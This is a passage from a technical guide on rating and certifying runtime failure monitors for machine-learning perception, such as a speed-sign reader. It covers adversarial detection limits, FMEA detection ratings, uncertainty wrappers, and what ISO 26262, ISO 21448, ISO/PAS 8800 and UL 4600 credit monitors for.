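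The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

No computer could carry out the search in step 2 for a realistic network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier. It does provide a way to check published claims. A detector's published error rates imply

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − error rate − false-alarm rate − missed-failure rate

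One CIFAR-10 detector had an error rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a missed-failure rate of at most 19% under attack. Together, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% against changes half as large. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any in existence. One of the 12, based on the Mahalanobis distance, implied an accuracy of 81%, when the best classifier reached 59%. Either these detectors amounted to an unreported breakthrough in classification, or their detection figures were wrong. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them.

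The argument doesn't prove that the figures were wrong, since unlimited computing might make robust classification easier. Tramèr considers this unlikely because training data seems to be the limiting factor. The theorem also doesn't cover stickers, the most obvious threat to a road sign. It requires a measure of distance in which the size of two changes combined is at most the sum of their sizes. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property.

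### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can make it accept a wrong answer. This removes doubt about whether the testers tried hard enough, but the guarantees cover only a minority of images. The certified detector that Tramèr examined had guarantees for 37% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255. A certified classifier had them for 39% against changes half as large, almost exactly as the theorem implies.

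Randomized smoothing, a method that works with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts the answers. If the most common class has a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up a share of at most p₂, the answer cannot change within

radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, the radius is 0.41. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A sticker that changes 100 values by 0.5 each moves the image by 5, far outside the guarantee.

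The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network that consistently reads a dirty 30 sign as an 80 can receive a certificate for the wrong reading. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that got past certified defences.

The computation required is another obstacle, because smoothing runs the network many times per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certifying fewer inputs while limiting the probability of accepting a non-robust one across future data. This limit is again an average, so an attacker who can choose the input may find a non-robust one that is accepted.

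### Physical limits and separate security ratings

Most of these experiments give the attacker more power than a person at the roadside has. That person can't adjust individual pixels in the car's camera image, and a sticker has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A sticker also can't alter the car's map, so a map comparison remains useful, but the attacker can choose a location with roadworks that the map doesn't show. An attacker could also put up a convincing fake 80 sign. The network would read it correctly, so there would be no network error to detect.

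Keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection against attackers. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* describes an attacker with full knowledge as unlikely in a hospital, because vendors disclose little about their products, but warns that adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. When Carlini and Wagner altered digits to evade dropout uncertainty in one network, 90% of them also fooled a network trained on different data. Arce and colleagues found that, against a model that predicts wine quality, an attacker who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything.

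There are good reasons to keep deliberate attacks out of the FMEA's ratings. An occurrence rating (O) means little for an attack, because its frequency depends on the attacker's motives and opportunities, not on the component. If the team entered results from adaptive evaluations as D or M, nearly every row would get a 10, and the team could no longer use the worksheet to tell a monitor that copes with dirt and snow from one that doesn't. The car industry has a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, under which teams rate an attack's feasibility by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes. Leaving attacks out of the FMEA is safe only if someone carries out the security analysis and the FMEA states that its ratings apply only to accidental errors.

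Adversarial examples can be useful even to a team that expects no attacker. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, a network that outlined livers well on ordinary CT scans did clearly worse after a barely visible change to a scan, a weakness its test score had not revealed. The paper recommends such inputs as a worst-case test and asks vendors to document their threat model and robustness tests so that hospitals can include them in their own risk analysis.

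## Turning measured detector performance into a rating

A team without measurements can assign a detection rating (D) by judgement. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* does this for an invented hospital workflow in which a network analyses a patient's scan and physicians use the result to choose a treatment. Its worksheet includes three causes of a faulty output.

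| Cause of the faulty output | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Input outside the model's valid range | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The paper assumes the worst D for a model whose robustness nobody has shown. An unsuitable input gets D = 3 because the resulting output should look obviously wrong. The analysis then adds a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful outcome back to its causes. An "and" gate in the tree means that a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also overlook the error, so the team could lower D on a second pass. The paper offers these values only as an illustration and warns that real ratings can vary widely. It doesn't work out how far to lower D, and the team would need to know how many errors the physicians miss to do so.

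### A scale with percentages

The paper takes its scale from Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (Huq et al., 2016), which tied each value of D to the share of failures that go undetected. Two later German publications use different scales. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, list the percentages their own department uses. Kornek, Hoinkis and colleagues (2024), in *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*, base D on who checks the work.

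| D | Undetected (Huq) | Undetected (Kornek and Bert) | Check in place (Kornek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 20% | 50–100% | None |
| 9 | 20% | 50% | None |
| 8 | 15% | 20% | Not systematic |
| 7 | 10% | 10% | Not systematic |
| 6 | 5% | 5% | One person |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | One person |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | One person |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Two people, or a later step |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | Two people, or a later step |
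| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | Found within the same step |

On the task group's scale, D = 3 for an unsuitable input means that only one in 200 such inputs goes undetected. That rate is plausible if someone sends the network the wrong type of scan, but much less plausible for a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

Physician review lowers D below 10 only if it misses at most 20% of the network's errors. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in only 46% of the cases where the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. A review that missed the other 54% would leave D at 10. On the scale based on the type of check, the same review would get a D between 4 and 6 because one person carries it out. A hospital can therefore improve its rating considerably just by choosing a different scale.

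Huq and the task group advise against relying on a single check. If an automatic detector misses 40% of the errors and a physician misses 33% of those that remain, 13% get past both, which rounds up to D = 8. The 33% must be measured on errors the detector missed, since these may also be harder for the physician to catch.

A rating can look better founded than it is when only some of its inputs were measured. Kalavagunta, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?*, studied the metal leaves that shape a radiotherapy beam. They derived O from 16,855 tests, 143 of which found a fault, but relied on experts to estimate D = 4 for monthly testing. Weekly tests are four to five times as frequent, so the team lowered D to 2 for them. This reduced the highest risk priority number (RPN) from 192 to 96, below the limit of 125. If the experts had started from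 D = 6, which means 5% of faults go undetected, a fivefold improvement would have given D = 4 for weekly tests, and the RPN would still have been 192.

Frequent testing makes sense for a metal leaf that stays out of position until someone repairs it. Rerunning the same detector on the same image doesn't lower D for a misread sign, because it gives the same result.

### Why AUROC is not enough

Research papers usually report a detector's AUROC, while a rating needs the share of failures it catches. Under the bell-curve assumption from the earlier estimates, the conversion is

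share of failures caught = Φ(√2 × z(AUROC) − z(1 − false-alarm rate))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the inverse of Φ. For an AUROC of 0.90, the first term is 1.41 × 1.28 = 1.81. At 5% false alarms, the second term is 1.64. The difference is 0.17, and Φ(0.17) is 0.57, so the detector catches 57% of failures.

| AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | Caught at 20% |
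|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 57% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still rates D = 10 on the task group's scale. D = 9 requires an AUROC of about 0.961, and D = 4 requires about 0.998. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 for a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Real scores may not follow bell curves, and when they don't, detectors with the same AUROC can deserve very different ratings. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of failures above every correct output and scores the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and at 5% false alarms it catches 81% of failures. Detector B ranks every failure above 90% of correct outputs but below the other 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but at 5% false alarms it catches no failures, because every alarm is for a correct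 output. The conversion is useful for reading papers, but a team that wants to lower a rating should count missed failures at its own threshold.

### A worked rating for the sign reader

Suppose the sign reader makes 200 errors in 10,000 readings, 140 of them in familiar conditions and 60 in snow or other conditions that its training data hardly covered. The monitor flags 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. A tenth of its alarms come too late for the car to respond before it reaches a dangerous speed.

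| | Errors | Flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 140 | 112 | – |
| Changed conditions | 60 | 18 | – |
| All | 200 | 130 (65%) | 117 (58.5%) |

The general calculation is

share controlled = (sum over conditions of share of failures × share caught) × share of alarms in time

which here gives (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.585. This assumes that the car responds safely to every timely alarm. A team that tested only in familiar conditions and ignored timing would report 80%. The correct figure is just below the 60% that counts as low diagnostic coverage in hardware.

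The weights must be shares of failures, not shares of driving. Suppose changed conditions account for only 1,000 of the 10,000 readings. Weighting by readings gives (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) × 0.9 = 67.5%, which is well above 60%. This figure is wrong because errors are four times as common in the changed conditions, so those conditions need more weight than their share of the driving.

Even with the correct method, the result depends on the mix of conditions in which failures occur, which is uncertain. If 74% of the failures occurred in familiar conditions instead of 70%, the monitor would control 60% of all failures. If a hard winter reduced that share to 40%, the monitor would control only 45%. A team that can't predict the mix should report each condition separately and base the rating on the worst mix it considers realistic.

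In car making, this result is evidence for the monitoring rating (M), because D covers only tests before release. The M scale has no percentages, so a detection rate of 58.5% doesn't translate directly. The draft wording for M = 6 requires detection and response in "many" operating conditions, which this result hardly fits. M = 7, a low probability of detection or timely response, is easier to defend. On the radiotherapy scale, where D also covers checks in use, missing 41.5% of failures means D = 10.

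### How many failures a test needs

A detector that catches every failure in a small test may still miss many in use. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a team that wants to claim with 95% confidence that its detector catches at least a share c of all failures has to see it catch n independent ones in a row, where

cⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(c)

Here n is the number of failures, not images. The last column shows how many readings it takes to collect n failures from a network that errs 2% of the time.

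| Share caught | D (Huq) | Failures needed, none missed | Failures needed, one missed | Readings for the no-miss test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 300 |
| 80% | 9 | 14 | 22 | 700 |
| 90% | 7 | 29 | 46 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 6 | 59 | 93 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 4 | 299 | 473 | 14,950 |

Six failures are enough to support a detection rate of 60% if the detector catches all six, because a detector with a true rate of 60% would do that less than 5% of the time. However, a good detector can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that catches 95% of failures has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so the team should plan a larger test that allows some misses.

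Severe failures are rarer, and each failure mode has its own row in the worksheet. The best network that Gao and colleagues tested made 17 of the most severe errors on 6,315 photographs. At that rate, it would take about 111,000 photographs to collect 299 such errors. A detector is harder to rate when its network is more accurate, because the team has to look longer for errors. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, the test for 99% would need 299,000 readings instead of about 15,000.

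Teams can save time by creating failures artificially, for example by adding digital dirt to photographs of signs. The result supports a rating only for failures like those, and real dirt may make the network more confident in its wrong answers than digital dirt does. The team also has to choose the threshold before the test, since a threshold tuned to catch the test failures will seem to perform better than it does.

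### Safety gained and availability lost

A missed-failure rate treats every error in a row as equally harmful and leaves out the cost of false alarms. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that cover both. They score each outcome for safety and for progress with the task, then average over the test data:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

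residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. In the simplest version, an output scores 0 for safety if it is wrong and the monitor accepts it, and 1 otherwise. An output scores 0 for progress if it is right and the monitor flags it. The invented detector from the first section caught 120 of 200 errors in 10,000 readings and raised 490 false alarms. Its safety gain is therefore 0.012, its residual hazard 0.008 and its availability cost 0.049. Dividing the residual hazard by the error rate of 0.02 gives the missed-failure rate of 40%, and dividing the availability cost by 0.98 gives the false-alarm rate of 5%.

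Converting the measures back in this way is a useful check. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, Guerin and colleagues report a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154 for a monitor that used the classifier's features. The network was wrong on 32.5% of the images, so the monitor caught 23% of the errors and flagged 23% of the correct answers, which is no better than flagging 23% of the images at random.

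The measures are more informative when the scores reflect consequences. Suppose 20 of the sign reader's 200 errors are severe, with a harm of 1 each, and the other 180 are minor, with a harm of 0.1 each. The total harm is 38. A monitor that catches 2 severe and 118 minor errors removes 13.8 of that harm, or 36%. One that catches all 20 severe errors and 100 minor ones removes 30, or 79%. Both monitors catch 120 of the 200 errors, so both miss 40%. An FMEA accounts for this difference by giving severe misreadings their own row, where the first monitor misses 90% and the second misses none.

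Guerin and colleagues also show how much a result can change when the test covers the whole system. They simulated a car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles. Its monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if the detector's boxes around pedestrians were inconsistent between frames. They scored the monitor across 53 runs with faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare, first by the detector's errors and then by accidents.

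| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor caught 76% of the errors with little downside. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The car stopped for good at the first alarm, so a false-alarm rate of about 9% per frame was enough to end most trips early. The monitor prevented four of about eight accidents, which is too small a sample for a precise estimate, and the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The simulated car could also stop instantly, which makes the safety result look better than it would be on a road.

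False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and its monitor rejected zones that seemed to contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed. The second figure is lower because a drone that rejects a good zone may find no other and have to open its parachute wherever it is.

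*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, likewise recommends evaluating monitors within the complete system, and notes that a simulator can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. In a more recent study of aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the network made errors on about 20% of images. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of these errors, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Missing half the errors would leave D at 10, and the aircraft would also lose many usable images.

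### Uncertainty wrappers

The sign reader's error rate depends on conditions the car can often measure, such as rain, darkness or dirt. An uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019, uses these measurements to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong, without changing the network inside. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) explains that the approach separates three sources of uncertainty: the model's fit to its task, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope.

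A decision tree sorts labelled readings into groups with similar conditions. For each group, the wrapper computes an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level, and it assigns that bound to any new reading that falls in the group. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls this bound a dependable uncertainty estimate. In an earlier example, the network misread 60 of 300 dirty signs and 140 of the other 9,700. With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most about 24% for dirty signs and 1.7% for the rest.

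A separate model estimates the probability that the car is outside the intended scope, for instance from its location. If the team treats every reading outside the scope as wrong,

total uncertainty = 1 − (1 − bound for the group) × (1 − probability of being out of scope)

Adding a 2% chance that the car has crossed a border to the bound of 1.7% gives a total estimate of 3.7%. Unlike softmax confidence, this estimate can use information that the network never receives, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) points out.

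A dependable uncertainty estimate can still be a poor failure detector. Suppose the car flags every reading with an uncertainty above 10%. It then flags all 300 dirty signs, catching 60 of the 200 errors and raising 240 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is only 2.4%, but the missed-failure rate is 70%, so D stays at 10. The wrapper assigns the same 1.7% uncertainty to all 9,700 clean signs, so its estimates can't separate the 140 wrong readings from the correct ones.

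The estimates are more useful for rating occurrence (O) or frequency (F), because they show where errors concentrate and how much restricting the function would help. If the car stopped using readings of dirty signs, the error rate among the readings it uses would fall from 2% to 1.4%.

Decision trees also create abrupt changes in the estimated uncertainty. A slightly dirtier sign can cross a boundary in the tree and jump from 1.7% to 24%, a problem the study of hard boundaries tries to reduce. Combining several readings of one sign is also difficult because their errors are not independent. If three frames each have an uncertainty of 24%, multiplying them gives 1.4%, but the same dirt is present in all three. The time-series version of the wrapper therefore estimates the uncertainty of the combined result directly.

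### Multiplying ranks

A well-measured D can still lead to a poor decision if the team multiplies it by the other two ratings to get an RPN, because all three are only ranks. On the radiotherapy scale, moving from D = 1 to D = 2 raises the share of undetected failures twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%, but only doubles the RPN. Moving from D = 6 to D = 7 doubles the share, from 5% to 10%, but raises the RPN by 17%.

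The ranking can put two failures of equal severity in the wrong order. Huq and the task group define O = 5 as a frequency below 0.2% and O = 10 as one above 5%.

| Failure | O | D | O × D | Undetected failures among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 25 | At most 0.2% × 2% = 0.004% |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 20 | At least 5% × 0.2% = 0.010% |

The second failure has the lower RPN but reaches patients at least two and a half times as often.

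Huq and the task group describe the scales as roughly logarithmic and the RPN as a relative substitute for risk, which rises whenever any of the three ratings gets worse. That is true, and it makes the RPN safe for comparing two versions of a row that differ in one rating. It doesn't justify comparing rows in which several ratings differ. If the scales were exactly logarithmic, adding the ratings would be more appropriate, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Kornek and Bert propose a weighted sum of this kind:

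score = weight for S × S + weight for O × O + weight for D × D

No factor has a larger weight than severity, and detection has the smallest. In their simulation, teams had to take an average of 3.6 additional actions per failure under the RPN, 1.7 under the car industry's action priority, and 1.3 to 3.5 under the weighted sum, depending on the weights. Taking fewer actions saves effort but doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

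A team with measurements can avoid the problem by recording the rate of silent failures next to the ratings. For the sign reader, that rate is 0.02 × 0.415, or 83 uncontrolled errors per 10,000 readings. The team can compare this rate across designs, and it falls when the network makes fewer errors or the monitor catches more of them.

### When a better rating changes the priority

The action priority replaces multiplication with a table, but in many cells of the final table the priority doesn't depend on D. Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022) reproduce the table in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* and estimate that D has about half the weight of O and a quarter of the weight of S. Sorting their table by whether D can change the priority gives the following result.

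| Severity | High whatever D is | D can change the priority | Low whatever D is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | O = 6–10 | O = 2–5 | O = 1 |
| 7–8 | O = 8–10 | O = 2–7 | O = 1 |
| 4–6 | – | O = 4–10 | O = 1–3 |
| 2–3 | – | O = 8–10 | O = 1–7 |
| 1 | – | – | O = 1–10 |

Of the 100 combinations of S and O, 16 are always High and 37 are always Low. In the other 47, a change in D can change the priority only if D moves to a different band. The bands are 1, 2–4, 5–6 and 7–10, so improving D from 10 to 7 never changes the priority.

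A new network with a dangerous failure mode is most likely to fall in the cells that are always High. In the 2018 VDA QMC draft, O = 10 applies to new technology without operating experience, or where conditions "vary widely and cannot be reliably predicted". If S is also 10, the priority is High even at D = 1. Panyukov and colleagues find a related inconsistency at O = 4 or 5, where D = 1 still gives Medium. They see no point in alerting management, because D = 1 means that the failure can't occur or that tests always find it.

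In the hospital example, the RPN and the action priority rank failures differently. The model that isn't robust has the highest RPN in the network's part of the worksheet, 240, but with S = 8, O = 3 and D = 10 its action priority is Medium. If physicians caught 95% of its errors, D would fall to 6 and the RPN to 144, but the priority would stay Medium. It would become Low at D = 4, when physicians miss at most 1% of the errors. A later row covers physicians who misinterpret a scan because of a faulty output. Its ratings are S = 10, O = 6 and D = 2, so its RPN is 120, but its action priority is High.

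Combining the priority table with the radiotherapy scale requires care. Kornek and Bert point out that the table suits the handbook's own scales and that users of other scales should review it first. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* nevertheless applies the action priority to radiotherapy, and treats both High and Medium as high-risk. If a hospital accepts the combination, it can work out how much evidence a lower priority requires. For a failure with S = 10 and O = 3, a Medium priority requires that at most 5% of failures go undetected, and supporting that figure takes 59 failures without a miss. A Low priority requires at most 1%, which takes 299 failures without a miss.

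The requirements for monitoring in cars are stricter still. The draft scale reserves M = 1 and M = 2 for monitors that "always" detect the failure and respond in time. A detector with a measurable missed-failure rate can't meet that condition, so the best rating it can get is M = 3, a high probability of detection. The draft priority table rates a failure with S = 10 and F = 4 or more as High at M = 3. AIAG's correction sheet confirms that the final table rates a failure with S = 9, which covers breaches of regulations, as Low only at M = 1, even when F is 2 or 3. A better confidence score can't bring the sign reader's rating down to Low, so the team has to make the error rarer or reduce its effect.

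## What safety standards accept from runtime monitors

An FMEA rating is the team's own judgement, but the company also has to satisfy an assessor who works from published safety standards. Under these standards, a monitor earns credit if it lets the team relax another requirement, for example by developing the network under less strict rules or claiming a lower rate of dangerous failures. The credit depends largely on what caused the network's wrong output.

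The sign reader could read a 30 sign as an 80 for three reasons. Radiation might flip a bit in the memory that stores the network's weights, which is a random hardware fault. A programmer might have swapped two entries in the list of speed limits, which is a systematic fault. Or the network might misread a dirty sign even though all the hardware and software work as designed, which is a functional insufficiency. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers hardware and systematic faults, ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies in systems with complex sensors, and ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both for AI. Most silent failures of a neural network are functional insufficiencies, so the precise percentages ISO 26262 gives for hardware don't apply to them.

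### ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), each safety requirement has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). The standard defines diagnostic coverage for random hardware faults.

A monitor on a neural network can qualify for this hardware credit through fault injection, in which engineers deliberately corrupt the network's stored weights and count how many of the resulting dangerous outputs the monitor catches. If 1,000 injected faults cause 40 dangerous outputs and the car handles 36 of them safely in time, the monitor has caught 90% of those failures. The benefit may be modest, because deep networks are not very vulnerable to such faults, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

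Salay and Czarnecki summarise ISO 26262's principle for software as reducing risk to an acceptable level through adequate rigour in development, without a focus on measuring error rates. They checked whether each of the standard's software requirements still works for machine learning. The table gives their verdict on the six error-detection mechanisms in the 2011 edition, with examples for the sign reader.

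| Mechanism | Use with a learned component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Unaffected | Reject a reading of 38 |
| Plausibility check | Limited to what a partial specification covers | Reject a "sign" that moves with the traffic |
| Detection of data errors | Limited in the same way | Reject a corrupted image |
| External monitoring | Limited in the same way | Compare with a map on a separate computer |
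| Control flow monitoring | Unaffected | Raise an alarm if the software skips a step |
| Diverse software design | Possible with different models or training data | Add a second network |

They conclude that these mechanisms generally work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. This supports using them but doesn't show how many errors they catch. Control flow monitoring, for instance, works on a network's software as it does on any other, but an ordinary image classifier performs the same steps whether or not it reads the sign correctly, so the monitor can't detect a misreading. The standard also gives no percentages for the six mechanisms.

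Other parts of the standard fit machine learning less well. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to learned components. One such technique forbids using the same variable name twice, which has no meaning for a set of weights. In the later study, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the weighted share of methods that remain usable if people can't interpret the software. Even with a full specification, the share was only 26% for verification methods, compared with 97% for testing methods. Teams that can't inspect a network therefore have good reason to put an inspectable component around it.

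### A simple monitor and a fallback

In this architecture, the network performs the difficult task while a small conventional program checks its output. If the output fails the check, the program switches to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a safe stop. The safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can specify, inspect and test with established methods.

ISO 26262 allows this arrangement through ASIL decomposition, which *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes as a way to reduce requirements through redundancy and diversity. A team can split an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements for independent components. It can also assign the full ASIL D to the monitor and leave the network at QM (ordinary quality management, with no special safety measures). In that case, the team must show that the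 monitor alone can meet the safety requirement and that no failure in the network can disable the monitor.

Salay and Czarnecki describe several versions of the architecture. In a safety envelope, the team replaces a requirement it can't fully specify with a stricter one it can. For example, the team can't fully define a pedestrian in code, but a program may be able to tell an object from empty road. A car that avoids every object also avoids pedestrians. In a simplex architecture, the car uses the network's answer unless the network's confidence is low, in which case it applies a cautious rule, such as treating any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. A confident error never triggers that rule, so this architecture doesn't protect against the silent failures considered here.

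A safety envelope for the sign reader could make the cruise control use the lower of the network's reading and the map's limit. On a street mapped as 30, no misreading could then make the car speed up to 80. The team could prove this without knowing anything about the network. But if a temporary 30 sign stands where the mapped limit is 80, the car's safety still depends on the network. If a road with an 80 sign is wrongly mapped as 30, the car stays at 30 even when the network reads the sign correctly. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component in this way, to the point where the system merely imitates the limiter.

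TR 5469 adds that a moving system doesn't respond instantly, so the monitor has to intervene while the system can still reach a safe state. A car that has reached 80 in a 30 zone needs time to slow down. The monitor must therefore act on the speed the car is about to reach, not just its present speed.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a conventional monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's rule required the network to detect any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, it caught 29 of the network's 31 failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, so the false-alarm rate per scene is probably below 3.6%.

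With only 31 failures, the true share caught could be from about 79% to 99%. The result also favours the monitor because Yang and Wang derived its rule from the same requirement they used to count failures. In one case, glare made the network miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the failure because an object it had been tracking disappeared. If the network had never detected the pedestrian, there would have been no tracked object to disappear.

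In both missed failures, the network confidently misclassified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not classify a pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can apply that rule to labelled recordings, but a car could apply it on the road only if it had already correctly identified the object as a pedestrian. Formal methods can show that a monitor implements its rule correctly, but not that the rule covers every dangerous error.

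### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the safety of the intended functionality, applies when a network misreads a dirty sign. According to Burton, the team has to set quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, as well as validation targets, which are the measured values it uses to argue that it has met the criteria. A monitor can help meet these criteria by stopping some of the network's errors before they become dangerous.

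Burton proposes making this credit explicit. For each class of error, the team sets a minimum share that the runtime measures must detect, and then shows that they reach it. He calls this share diagnostic coverage, borrowing the hardware term. In the simplest case, with one class of error,

required share = 1 − (acceptable rate of silent failures ÷ network's error rate)

If the sign reader makes 200 errors in 10,000 readings and only one of them may be a silent failure, the monitor has to catch 99.5% of the errors. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the team has to test the monitor on 598 errors without a miss, which takes about 30,000 readings. If a better network makes 50 errors in 10,000 readings, the monitor has to catch 98% of them, and the team needs 149 errors without a miss. Because errors are rarer, collecting that many still takes about 30,000 readings.

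By the rule of three, the team would need the same number of readings to test the network and monitor together. Splitting the claim into an error rate and a detection rate therefore does not reduce the testing needed on representative data. It helps only if the team can collect failures faster another way, such as by deliberately driving in bad weather. The result then supports credit only for failures of that kind.

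Burton's example of a pedestrian detector shows why the credit given to runtime monitors has to differ between error classes. Sensor comparison can reveal missed pedestrians, and plausibility checks and out-of-distribution detection can remove false detections. He asks for a measured detection rate for each of these measures. His table lists no runtime measure for wrong classifications.

ISO's specification *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) extends this approach to AI. Its full text is not free, but the official catalogue summary includes "architectural measures for the control and mitigation of failures" and the evidence needed for an overall safety argument. A monitor can therefore be part of that argument, but the summary does not specify any fixed credit for it.

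The requirements for a monitor come from the requirements for the whole AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for these requirements, including the definition of possible inputs, the safety analysis and insufficiencies found in operation. For example, if drivers report that the sign reader misses signs on electronic displays, the team should turn this into a new requirement and check whether the monitor meets it.

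ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the team has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for its components. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), existing standards do not provide this division for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. Without it, the team has no acceptable rate to enter in the formula above, so even a precisely measured detection rate can't show that the monitor is good enough.

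### UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers vehicles that operate without a human driver's supervision. It would apply to a sign-reading network in a driverless taxi, but not to the same network in a system that only assists a driver. The company has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It can claim only as much credit for a monitor as that argument justifies.

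*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, lists what UL 4600 requires of machine learning. The company needs acceptable training and test data, arguments that its testing follows best practice, and functions that are acceptably robust to variation in the data. This last requirement matters most for a monitor, because a detection rate measured on summer photographs is weak evidence of robustness. Schmitt and colleagues criticise UL 4600 and the ISO standards for not prescribing specific techniques. Without them, two assessors could reasonably give the same monitor different credit.

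UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once vehicles are in use. The number of alarms is easy to track but doesn't reveal silent failures. A taxi company would have to find those another way, such as by having people label a random sample of recorded signs.

### IEC 61508, TR 5469 and learned monitors

IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for functional safety, from which ISO 26262 derives. Its second edition (2010) recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety integrity levels. This recommendation applies to AI used as a safety measure, such as a learned monitor that decides how to respond to a fault. TR 5469 notes that the recommendation is under review for future editions.

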